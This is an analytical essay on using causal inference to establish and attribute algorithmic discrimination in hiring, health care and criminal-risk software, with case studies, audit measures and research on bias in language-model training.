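The raw gap and the total effect have opposite signs because socioeconomic status is a confounder. Changing someone's politics would not change her status, so the total effect leaves status out, while the raw gap includes it. The difference between the two, about 11 points, is the part of the gap that comes from liberals being poorer. (The equations printed in the paper's appendix draw belief and status independently, which would leave no confounding. The published figures only make sense with the link that the text describes.)

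The direct effect and the two indirect effects add up to +0.0447, while the total effect is +0.0272. The paper doesn't comment on the mismatch, but it follows from the definitions, because each of the three effects is measured by starting from a conservative and changing one thing. The simulation converts a candidate's attributes into a probability along an S-shaped curve, so the same advantage raises a candidate's probability less if she starts near the bottom of the curve. Community service and residence together add 16.2 points when measured on conservatives but only 14.45 points when measured on liberals, who already bear the direct penalty. The second figure is the total effect minus the direct effect. *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (2018) proves the general relation, in which the indirect effect equals the total effect plus the direct effect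 computed in reverse, starting from the other group. An expert who testifies that some percentage of a gap is "due to" one factor should therefore also say which group the calculation started from.

Each side in a lawsuit could pick a favourable number from this table. The employer could point out that being liberal raises a person's chances by 2.7 points overall. A liberal applicant could reply that the employer takes off 11.7 points for her politics, and that the average liberal's community service does not help her if she has done none. The US Supreme Court took a view similar to the applicant's in *Connecticut v. Teal*, where good overall promotion rates did not excuse an exam that excluded particular people.

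### From effects to legal categories

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) try to connect such effects to discrimination law. They start with two imaginary universities. At the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while other departments admit 10%. No department considers an applicant's sex. At the second, the department makes no difference, but the university adds 14 percentage points to every man's chance of admission. Both universities admit men at a rate 14 points higher than women, roughly the gap in Berkeley's six largest departments in 1973. The overall gap therefore can't distinguish the two universities, though a table of admissions by department would.

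An analyst would ordinarily need a causal graph of every variable to separate the mechanisms. Under the Standard Fairness Model, she instead sorts the variables into four groups, without having to decide how the variables within a group affect one another: the protected characteristic, the outcome, the mediators that the characteristic influences, and the confounders that it does not influence. She must assume that no hidden variable links the groups, apart from whatever links the characteristic to the confounders. One of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict reoffending. In one Florida county, it classified non-white defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white ones. Race is the protected characteristic, age and sex are the confounders, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the severity of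 the charge.

The 9-point gap then has a direct part, an indirect part through the mediators and a spurious part through the confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim link direct effects to disparate treatment, and indirect and spurious effects to disparate impact. If business necessity covers a variable, such as a relevant engineering qualification, the analyst exempts the part of the gap that runs through it and treats the rest as discriminatory.

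Direct effects correspond only loosely to disparate treatment. A direct effect doesn't prove intent, which the law usually requires. Conversely, a graph that includes all the inputs of Marta's software will show no direct effect, even though a British court might treat the penalty for the women's society as direct discrimination.

The treatment of spurious effects is closer to the law. It conflicts with the view of Binkyte and colleagues, who say that a gap produced by confounding should not count as discrimination. In their simulation, that view would excuse the 11 points that come from liberals being poorer. But a disparate-impact claimant has to show that a practice produced a gap between groups, not that group membership produced it. If women applicants were poorer than men for reasons unrelated to their sex, and the manufacturer demanded an expensive private certificate, women could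 still challenge the certificate requirement.

### Who decides which pathways are justified

In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) define bias as an unjustified direct causal effect. They use "disparity" more narrowly than most people do, for a direct or indirect causal effect that includes a bias somewhere along its path. On these definitions, Duke Power's hiring in *Griggs* had a diploma bias, not a racial bias, and the diploma bias produced a racial disparity because race affected who had a diploma. Marta's software likewise has a career-break bias that produces a sex disparity.

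In Traag and Waltman's terms, Duke Power had no racial bias, but the result was still unfair with respect to race. Saying there was no racial bias sounds odd, and a company's lawyers might quote it, but the wording identifies the causal link that somebody could change. The developer can't change how couples share childcare, but it can change how many points it deducts for a career break. Traag and Waltman also warn against treating the variable with the causal effect as the accountable party. When a review panel's decisions depend on applicants' sex, the panel is accountable.

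Traag and Waltman also allow that a direct effect of a protected characteristic may be justified, whereas Binkyte and colleagues treat any such effect as discriminatory. A film company that considers only women for the role of a queen would presumably be discriminating under Binkyte and colleagues' definition but not under Traag and Waltman's.

The two approaches also disagree about long paths, even when they use the same graph and numbers. Suppose that Marta's previous employer unfairly gave men the prestigious projects, and that the manufacturer's software scores applicants on the projects they have led. Choosing engineers by their record is itself defensible. Binkyte and colleagues accept a path if at least one variable on it is a legitimate basis for the decision, so the project record makes the whole path acceptable and the software is cleared. Traag and Waltman consider everything after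 a single unjustified link unfair, so their approach does not clear the software.

Better data would not end this disagreement. Data can show that a path accounts for 7 points of a gap, but whether it should account for any is an ethical question, as Traag and Waltman say. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, point out that a person's employment history can look like evidence of qualification when it partly reflects earlier discrimination or an unequal share of caring for relatives. In practice, legislatures and courts decide which paths are acceptable, through tests such as business necessity, so an expert who labels a mediator "legitimate" is making that decision for them.

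### How far the answer depends on the graph

Even if everyone agreed about what is justified, they would still need the right causal graph. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) observes that most causal definitions of fairness rely on one. Experts can draw the graph, or a program can try to infer it from patterns in the data, such as whether two variables stay correlated when a third is held constant. But different graphs can produce the same patterns, in which case the program has to leave some arrows without a direction.

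In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) tested several causal discovery programs on 100,000 simulated records with a known causal graph. Three widely used programs found the right connections but could not determine the direction of three of the seven arrows, and more data would not have helped. The researchers also used the Florida records behind the COMPAS debate to estimate the effect of race on whether a person reoffended within two years. The total effect ranged from 0.050 to 0.125, depending on the graph. The indirect effect through age and sex, which they treated as proxies, changed from +0.096 to −0.064 when they reversed the arrow between race and age. A claimant could therefore present a graph that shows indirect discrimination against black defendants, while the party being sued presents one that shows indirect discrimination in their favour,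 and both graphs could be consistent with the data.

This range partly reflects implausible graphs. Neither race nor age determines the other, but the programs allowed arrows in both directions because the researchers had specified only that race, sex and age come before a criminal record. A sensible expert would discard both arrows, but she would then have to explain why race and age are correlated in these records. A likely reason is that police do not arrest people at random.

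Common sense cannot settle every dispute over causal pathways. The Adult dataset, drawn from US census records, is a standard test of whether a program can predict who earns more than $50,000. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) estimated from this data that the direct effect of sex on income was 2.5 points and the indirect effect through marital status was 17.5. Because the direct effect was below its threshold of 5 points, the paper reported only indirect discrimination. On Dutch census data, the same method gave almost the opposite result, with a direct effect of 22 points and an indirect effect of 0.1. In the 2023 experiments, three of the four programs found no direct arrow from sex to income in the Adult data. Zanna and colleagues ran three programs on a somewhat different selection of its variables. Two found a direct arrow, although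 both were of types that had found none in the 2023 experiments, and the third was inconclusive.

Small samples also make it harder to divide a disparity among its causal pathways. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the records of 299 heart-failure patients. It estimated the direct effect of sex on death as −6.88 points under a medical expert's causal graph and +3.17 points under one that a program had inferred. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The standard deviation under the expert's graph exceeded 39 points, so the small sample explains the change in sign as well as the choice of graph does.

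Some researchers hope that language models can supply the missing knowledge, because these models can draw on what the variables mean. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to propose causal graphs for Alzheimer's disease. In 12 of 15 runs, the graph led to the wrong conclusion about the effect of sex on scores in a memory and reasoning test. Their own prompting method produced the most accurate graphs on average, but it led to the wrong conclusion in all five of its runs, mostly because it left out the arrow from sex. Current models may well do better, but a graph that is mostly right can still lack the path that a lawsuit is about.

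Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors attach a "Causal Card" to each claim about fairness, recording its assumptions, what is missing from the data, and whether the finding is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. One of their programs found no path from race to income in the Adult data. They note that "no path identified under this specification" is a much weaker statement than "race has no effect". In court, an unresolved finding would hurt whoever bears the burden of proof, usually the claimant in the United States but sometimes the employer in Europe.

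### Missing variables and missing people

Even a correct graph of the measured variables can mislead if an important variable is unmeasured. Comparing men and women within a department isolates the direct effect only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Binkyte and colleagues point out that women who apply to a department dominated by men may be more motivated than the average man who applies there. If so, equal admission rates would conceal a bias against women, and the usual reading of the Berkeley figures would be too generous to the university.

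An analyst can't adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded, but she can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn her conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) also applies it to faults in the data, including labels that stand in for what the developer wants to predict, like the past hiring decisions behind Marta's score.

Mediators can also influence each other. Suppose a career break delays an engineer's next promotion and the software penalises both the break and the delay. An analyst generally can't measure the effects of the two separately. Binkyte and colleagues mention the remedy of treating such mediators as a single bundle, but this is of little help if the manufacturer can justify one part of the bundle and not the other.

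The way people are selected into a dataset can make a disparity appear where none exists. Binkyte and colleagues describe an analyst who studies hiring using a labour union's records. Suppose that 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives apply for jobs and employers hire 30% of each group. Of those hired, 80% join the union. Of those not hired, 40% of the liberals join, out of conviction, but only 10% of the conservatives do. The union's records would then contain 240 hired people from each group, along with 280 unsuccessful liberals and 70 unsuccessful conservatives. An analyst using only these records would calculate that employers hired 46% of liberals and 77% of conservatives. Adding more union members to the data would not correct this error, but it would make her more confident in the result.

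Relying on a company's own records carries a similar risk. The manufacturer's files contain only people who applied, and if its reputation had discouraged all but the most determined women, those who did apply would be unusually strong. If they passed at the same rate as men, that would be poor evidence of fairness.

### Real decisions

Few researchers have applied these methods to decisions that institutions actually made, rather than to benchmark data. One exception is *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (2025), by Maasch, Gan and colleagues. Their method searches only for the variables that directly influence the decision, rather than mapping the whole causal graph, then tests whether the protected characteristic still makes a difference once those variables are held constant. It assumes that the data include every direct influence on the decision.

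Maasch and colleagues applied their method to the American system for allocating donor livers, using records of 21,101 adults from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022. Sex affected the chance of receiving a liver in ways that the measured factors did not fully explain. The method took into account factors including medical urgency, age, region, weight and diagnosis. Two other methods also found a direct effect of sex but disagreed about the remaining influences, and one of them produced a causal graph in which a patient's weight affects their sex. Maasch and colleagues call their results preliminary, which seems right. The finding is a good reason to investigate how the system ranks women, but it doesn't identify what anyone did wrong.

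The same team examined the COMPAS scores of 6,150 black and white defendants. All three methods found that race had a direct effect on the score. But the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, so the effect must run through something missing from the data, perhaps other answers on the questionnaire. The direct discrimination measured by the analysis is therefore the part of the gap that nobody has yet traced. A court would be seriously mistaken to treat it as proof that the developer programmed the software to use race, but would have every reason to ask the developer which answers were responsible.

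If the developer let Marta's auditor run the software, she would be better placed than these researchers, who had to infer from past records what had influenced each decision. She could establish every causal link between the file and the score by experiment, but she would still have to argue about the earlier links, between an applicant's sex and the contents of the applicant's file.

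## Did the algorithm create the disparity or reproduce an earlier one?

Before the manufacturer bought its software, its own recruiters read every file, and they may have favoured men too. If they did, the manufacturer could accept that women's pass rate is now 12 points lower than men's and still deny that the software is to blame, because women would have missed those interviews anyway. To check this, an auditor has to imagine the hiring round without the software while keeping Marta's sex the same.

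Binkyte and colleagues describe this as a second version of the but-for test. A court asks whether a human would have made the same decision without the algorithm, instead of imagining a person of another sex or race. They argue that courts are already moving towards this version, but their main evidence is *Pickett* and *Loomis*, American criminal cases in which defendants challenged DNA-matching software and a score for the risk of reoffending. Neither was a discrimination suit, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a rejected job applicant.

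Used alone, the second test could reward past discrimination, because the manufacturer's defence would be easier the more its old recruiters had discriminated. Suppose they would have rejected Marta because she is a woman. She would then have missed the interview with or without the software, so on a but-for test the software did not cause her loss. The two arsonists whose fires met could offer the same excuse.

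### The audit measure

Binkyte and colleagues turn the second test into a number. They estimate the total effect of the protected characteristic on the algorithm's output, then subtract its total effect on past human decisions:

Δ = total effect on the algorithm's output − total effect on past human decisions

An auditor can calculate this without seeing inside the algorithm. The result falls into one of seven categories. In the invented examples below, −8 means that being a woman lowers an applicant's chances by 8 percentage points.

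| Category | Past human decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | −8 | −8 |
| Amplification | −8 | −12 |
| Mitigation | −8 | −3 |
| Reversal | −8 | +4 |
| Neutralisation | −8 | 0 |
| New disparity | 0 | −8 |
| No disparity | 0 | 0 |

A court would need both numbers, because the difference alone is ambiguous. A Δ of −5 could mean that the software raised a penalty for women from 8 points to 13, introduced a 5-point penalty where there was none, or cut an advantage for women from 8 points to 3.

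Binkyte and colleagues tested the measure on their simulated hiring data, in which being liberal raised a person's chance of being hired by 2.65 points overall, even though employers directly penalized it. They then compared four predictors with the employers' decisions.

| Predictor | Inputs | Effect of being liberal | Δ | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Everything in the model of human decisions | +0.0265 | 0 | Replication |
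| Proxy-heavy | Politics, residence | −0.0842 | −0.1107 | Reversal |
| Biased | The same, plus an extra penalty for liberals | −0.2187 | −0.2452 | Reversal |
| Fairer | Socioeconomic status, community service | +0.0811 | +0.0546 | Amplification |

In the last row, the predictor that Binkyte and colleagues call fairer ignores politics and residence, so it drops the employers' penalty for being liberal, as most people would want. But without the penalty, liberals' community service gives them a larger advantage, 8.11 points instead of 2.65. The improvement therefore falls, awkwardly, into the same category as software that worsens a penalty against women. Binkyte and colleagues allow that the change might be either a correction or an overcorrection, and the category doesn't distinguish the two.

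Their account of the proxy-heavy predictor also needs correcting. They use it to show that proxies can do harm even when a model never receives the protected characteristic, but according to their appendix, this model receives it, as does every predictor except the fairer one. It lacks socioeconomic status, the confounder in the simulation, so it uses a person's politics as a proxy for her circumstances. That would explain why its effect, −0.0842, equals the raw hiring gap. The correlation between politics and socioeconomic status was no part of the employers' bias, but it has become a real penalty for being liberal, much as the hiring freeze in the developer's old records became a penalty for belonging to a women's society.

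The measure also compares groups, so it can miss changes in which people are rejected. Suppose the old recruiters avoided women under 30 because they expected them to have children, while the software avoids women with career breaks. If each lowered women's chances by 12 points, the software would count as replicating the earlier disparity. But the two would reject different women, and the recruiters might have interviewed Marta, who is 41.

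### Why replication is not a defence

The law does not excuse a company because its algorithm reproduces an old bias. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives learning from discriminatory human decisions as an example of how an algorithm comes to discriminate. A disparate-impact claim concerns the company's present practice and does not depend on its earlier record.

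Even if the algorithm mitigated an earlier disparity, Marta may still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that calling a model "necessary" makes little sense when such an alternative exists, and *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites research suggesting that one may be readily available in many settings. Comparing the algorithm with a better one is therefore more useful to her claim than comparing it with no algorithm.

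Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use a different baseline. On their definition, a model amplifies a disparity if the gap in its output exceeds the gap in the trait that matters, such as the ability to do an engineer's job. Software that copies a 12-point gap in past hiring therefore amplifies the disparity by all 12 points if men and women are equally able, but by none if past hiring tracked ability perfectly. Since the trait usually can't be measured, they treat amplification as a reason to investigate, which seems the right way to treat all seven categories.

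### Choosing the decisions to compare

The developer trained its software on its earlier customers' decisions, not the manufacturer's. Suppose being a woman lowered an applicant's chances by 12 percentage points at those firms but by only 4 at the manufacturer. If the software also lowers women's chances by 12 points, it reproduces the disparity at the earlier customers and triples the one at the manufacturer. It would then be correct to find both that the developer copied an existing bias and that the manufacturer brought a larger bias into its own decisions by using the software.

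An auditor must also choose what to compare with the past. Binkyte and colleagues define their test in terms of the decision a person makes with the algorithm's help, but their formula uses the algorithm's own output. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that the two can give opposite results. They studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database for candidates to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has first offered recruiters a list of candidates, which they can skip. The study covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

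| Who chose the candidates | Women's contact rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 81.3% |
| The top of the list, with no recruiter involved | 69.9% |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, then searched | 85.4% |

The system's own list made women's position worse, but the recruiters who used it ended up with a more equal selection than those who did not. This result is more encouraging about human review than the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which participants mostly followed biased recommendations. But Jobindex's recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on how difficult a vacancy seemed, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from those where they did not. The figures are also raw rates, not causal effects.

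Randomisation removes that doubt. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial of 4,681 cases in which American social workers decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Chance determined whether a team could consult an algorithm's risk score, so the cases without it show what would have happened without the algorithm. Access to the score did not widen disparities. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, although Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Gaps in harm between groups also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount.

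An algorithm can also change the gap between groups without using the characteristic that defines them. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a pretrial risk score that used neither race nor gender as an input. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. It seemed to widen an existing gender gap and to have little effect on racial ones. The score had a limited influence on the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 25% when the judge had.

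Few employers will run such a trial, so most auditors will have to rely on old records. These are incomplete because, as Ben-Michael and colleagues explain, past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. A company never learns how well the people it rejected would have worked. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that this missing data can even reverse a bias. In their model, software that predicts whom managers hired inherits the managers' prejudice, but software that predicts the performance of those they hired may favour the group they disliked, because its members had to be unusually good to be hired.

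The comparison also requires data on people's protected characteristics, which many organisations avoid collecting. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not consider it, and Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names where it was missing. That method would not work for disability. An organisation making a kind of decision for the first time also has no earlier human decisions to compare against. Binkyte and colleagues suggest confidential access for independent auditors, or synthetic data, though they concede that synthetic data can't support a formal causal finding.

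### What the cut-off adds

Binkyte and colleagues average predicted probabilities, so their figures leave out the effect of turning scores into yes-or-no decisions. That step can create most of a disparity. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company that has hired 49 of every 100 women who applied and 51 of every 100 men. It trains a model on these records to score applicants using only their sex. The best possible score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man, which exactly matches the past hiring rates. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires every man and no women, and the gap in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

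To find where the other 98 points came from, they subtract each person's score from the decision, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. They call the result the margin complement:

- For each man, 1 − 0.51 = 0.49
- For each woman, 0 − 0.49 = −0.49

The difference between the two is 0.98. Adding the 0.02 already present in the scores gives the whole gap of 1.

In this example, a cut-off of one half agrees with the past decisions only 51% of the time. A lottery that gave each applicant a chance equal to her score would agree 50.02% of the time and keep the gap at 2 points. The cut-off looks like a neutral technical choice because it minimises errors, but compared with the lottery it gives the company less than one extra correct prediction per hundred applicants.

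Real scores use more information and rarely produce such extreme results. But suppose that Marta's score is the percentage chance that the earlier customers would have hired her, and that women's scores average 3 points lower than men's. Then 3 points of the 12-point gap in interviews come from the scores, and the other 9 come from the cut-off of 70. A different cut-off might narrow the gap instead of widening it.

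Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found a similar effect in a model that labels photographs. The model exaggerated the association between men and objects such as keyboards, and it labelled 75.6% of the images as showing men when the true share was 71.2%. When they moved the threshold until the two shares matched, without retraining the model, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

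Plecko and Bareinboim also divide the cut-off's contribution among the direct, indirect and spurious pathways. They prove that if a score is the best possible prediction, and their assumptions about the causal graph hold, it carries exactly the effects already present in the outcome it predicts. The cut-off then accounts for anything extra. They applied the method to three real datasets, though the decisions in two of them are imaginary:

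- In intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, they considered a rule that would keep the half of patients at highest risk in the most acute unit. Race had a direct effect that lowered Black patients' chances of a place, while factors such as age, chronic illness and test results raised them. The cut-off enlarged the effects in both directions.
- In 2018 US census data, they considered a bonus for new government employees whom a model expected to earn above the median. Sex had a strong direct effect in men's favour, and the cut-off added to it. The cut-off made no significant difference to the part of the gap that ran through family status, education and work.
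- In the Florida COMPAS data, race had no detectable direct effect on recorded reoffending but a significant one on the software's predictions. The cut-off contributed along every pathway, and a small minority of defendants accounted for the direct effect.

The Florida result matters most for responsibility because it shows a disparity that is not in the recorded outcomes. The cut-off can't fully explain this disparity, since the software's predictions already differ from what a perfect score would give, and the developer would have to explain the rest.

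Plecko and Bareinboim propose that regulators distinguish two kinds of business necessity. Under the weak kind, a company may carry over a justified difference from the past but may not use a cut-off that enlarges it. Under the strong kind, the company may also use such a cut-off. If career breaks did predict poorer work, the weak kind would let the manufacturer keep the 3 points that come from the scores but not the 9 that come from the cut-off.

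A penalty changes an individual's result only if it moves their score across the cut-off. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that removes the influence of protected proxies from a score and flags the decision only if this moves the applicant across the cut-off. The audit would flag Marta's rejection because her score rises from 58 to 78, but it would not flag the decision about a woman whose score rises from 75 to 95, even though she lost the same 20 points.

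### Who should answer

If an employer trains software on its own records and the software reproduces a disparity in them, the employer bears the most responsibility, because its bias predates the software. If the developer instead trained the software on other firms' records, the developer has to explain why it sold a product that reproduces those firms' bias, and the customer has to explain why it didn't check for that bias.

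If the scores show a wider gap than the records they came from, the model builder is the first party to investigate. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes one way that software for marking students' answers can widen a gap. When the training data contain few answers from students who are still learning English, the software learns what good work is mostly from other students' answers, and the gap in its marks can be wider than the gap in human graders' marks.

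If the disparity in scores is no larger than the earlier disparity but the disparity in decisions is, whoever set the cut-off should be responsible for the difference. That is often the deployer. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes colleges that buy software to predict which students will drop out. The vendor chooses the inputs, the training data and what to predict, while the college controls the cut-off and little else. Using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, the researchers tested six ways of adjusting a model's output without changing the model. The adjustments shifted errors between groups without consistently reducing disparities, and two of them favoured groups that were already better off. A deployer can therefore be responsible for its cut-off but unable to correct the scores it bought. If the developer supplied 70 as the default and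 the manufacturer never changed it, both companies contributed to the cut-off.

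## How is bias traced to a particular choice in building or using a system?

Comparing a system with the people it replaced can show that it widened a gap, and whether this happened in the scores or at the cut-off, but not which of the developer's choices was responsible. To find that out, someone has to make the choice differently and see whether the gap changes. Outsiders can rarely do this because most commercial software is proprietary. In the clearest documented case, researchers obtained an algorithm's inputs and scores, along with the medical records of the people it scored.

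### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, software helps to pick the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without race as an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

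The software's bias appeared only when the researchers compared patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. In a simulation that closed this gap, the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A comparison of outcomes would not have revealed the bias. Black patients made up only 11.9% of the sample, so the software seemed, if anything, to favour them. Its predictions also looked accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995.

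The bias came from the choice of target, the quantity a model learns to predict. The developer had used future health care costs as a stand-in for future illness. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of poorer access to care and less trust in doctors, among other reasons. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

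To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. Only the target differed.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

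This comparison is much stronger evidence than a gap in outcomes. A gap could come from differences in age, illness or insurance, or from any of the developer's choices, and an analyst who has only the records must rule these out with a causal graph that may be wrong. The three models learned from the same patients and inputs by the same procedure, so none of these can explain why one model's top group was 14.1% Black and another's 26.7%.

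The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its national data from 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and cost, and kept the rest of the model, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The choice of target and unequal access to care both pass the but-for test, since predicting cost would have done no harm if equally ill patients had cost the same. Of these two causes, the developer controlled only the target.

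The experiment also can't show who chose cost or what they knew. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since the programmes existed partly to save money and a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms had used cost to measure accuracy. But the manufacturer could reproduce the problem from its own data once someone asked, so it could have found the problem earlier. It would take documents and witnesses to establish whether anyone there had thought to compare patients' health by race.

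The equivalent test for Marta's software, which predicts whom managers hired, would be to retrain it to predict job performance and count how many women score at least 70. This test would be harder to run because nobody has performance records for the people those managers rejected.

### Retraining with one choice changed

The same experiment works for other choices, such as the training data or the training settings. The researcher changes one, keeps the others fixed, and measures the disparity in each finished model. Training a large language model many times is expensive, so most researchers compare models that others have built with controlled differences.

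In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models that were identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. They measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, to the same sentence with the opposite word, so that 50% means no preference. On one of their two tests, the ten overall scores were within 3.94 percentage points of each other, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points. Some categories contain fewer than 100 test sentences, so a few changed answers can change a score substantially. Still, an expert who retrains Marta's software once without data on career breaks and finds a smaller gap would have to show that a new seed alone would not have reduced the gap as much.

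Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models whose developers had varied only the training data. Leaving out Reddit text moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top-ranked tenth of documents raised the stereotype score by 3.70 points with one body of text and lowered it by 1.85 points with another. The filter's effect depended on the data, so there is no general answer to how much bias it causes.

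A developer may also want to know which stage of training is responsible. Language models first learn from huge amounts of text (pre-training), then from curated examples and feedback that teach them to follow instructions and human norms (post-training). *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten post-trained models with their pre-trained versions, using 70,800 pairs of fictional job candidates per model across 177 occupations. Post-training made the advantage of women and of Black candidates about five times as large, and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

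The comparison is harder to interpret because the pre-trained models barely responded to qualifications either. Post-training raised the weight on every qualification by between 235% and 352%. Part of the change therefore probably came from the models starting to respond to the files at all, though the advantages of women and Black candidates grew by larger percentages. Post-training also involves many choices, and the experiment changes all of them at once.

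Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a similar comparison on ten families of models, with 121,600 hiring decisions per model, and found a different pattern. Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points, and the penalty grew in eight of the ten families. The shift in favour of Black applicants practically disappeared when they left out two families. Their tests of intermediate versions of one family, Olmo, suggest that the age penalty came from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. The same step did the most to improve the model's ability to choose applicants by skill.

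Yahia and colleagues, by contrast, found that stereotypes formed early in pre-training (within the first 7% for one model) and changed little afterwards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) likewise reported that when researchers swapped the instruction data of different models, the models' cognitive biases mostly followed the pre-trained model rather than the instruction data. Cognitive biases are errors of judgement, not prejudices against groups, so this result only indirectly supports Yahia and colleagues' finding. The studies can all be right, because preferring a stereotyped sentence and rejecting a job applicant are different outputs. A developer who finds that one of them arises in pre-training should not assume that the other does too.

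Finding the stage where a bias arose narrows down which team, and sometimes which company, made the relevant choices, since one firm can post-train a model that another pre-trained. It does not establish what the team intended. An advantage for women could come from a deliberate effort to counter stereotypes, or it could be a side effect that nobody measured.

### Finding the training examples behind an output

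Training-data attribution looks for the particular examples that drove an output. The ideal test would remove one example, retrain the model with everything else fixed, and measure how much the output changes. A large model has far too many examples for that, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function:

Influence of example z on output q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's error on a piece of text, and ∇L is its gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters affect that error. The matrix H describes how the average error curves as the parameters change. Roughly, an example scores highly if the parameter changes that would help the model predict it would also make the output more likely. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the error, which is rarely true of neural networks.

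Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked these estimates against real retraining. They removed every sentence that showed a given grammatical pattern or supported a given fact, then trained a second model without them. If the second model did not learn the pattern or fact, the removed sentences had taught it to the first model, and a good influence function should rank them highly. They tested three versions of the method on models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work by Ruis and others in which the documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

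Group bias is probably harder to trace than grammar, because the test requires that specific examples carry the property, and a stereotype may have no such examples. Yahia and colleagues found that models preferred stereotyped sentences more strongly when the words in them occurred together more often in the training text, a correlation that appeared early in training. If this co-occurrence explains the preference, the preference comes from word pairings spread across an enormous number of documents, each with almost no influence of its own.

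Planted bias is easier to study because researchers know which examples an attribution method should find. In a test described in *f-INE* (2025), researchers added 50 slanted examples about a public figure to a clean set of instructions, and the trained model became negative about that person. Marta's case is somewhere in between, because the files from the hiring freeze are a small, identifiable batch. Her auditor might do better to delete the whole batch and retrain than to rank files one by one. Checking attributions by retraining can take a lot of computing for language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports using about 5,700 hours of GPU time on it, but résumé-scoring software trained on 200,000 records needs far less computing to retrain.

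*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim about what influenced a model. A court should therefore ask an expert which other methods she tried.

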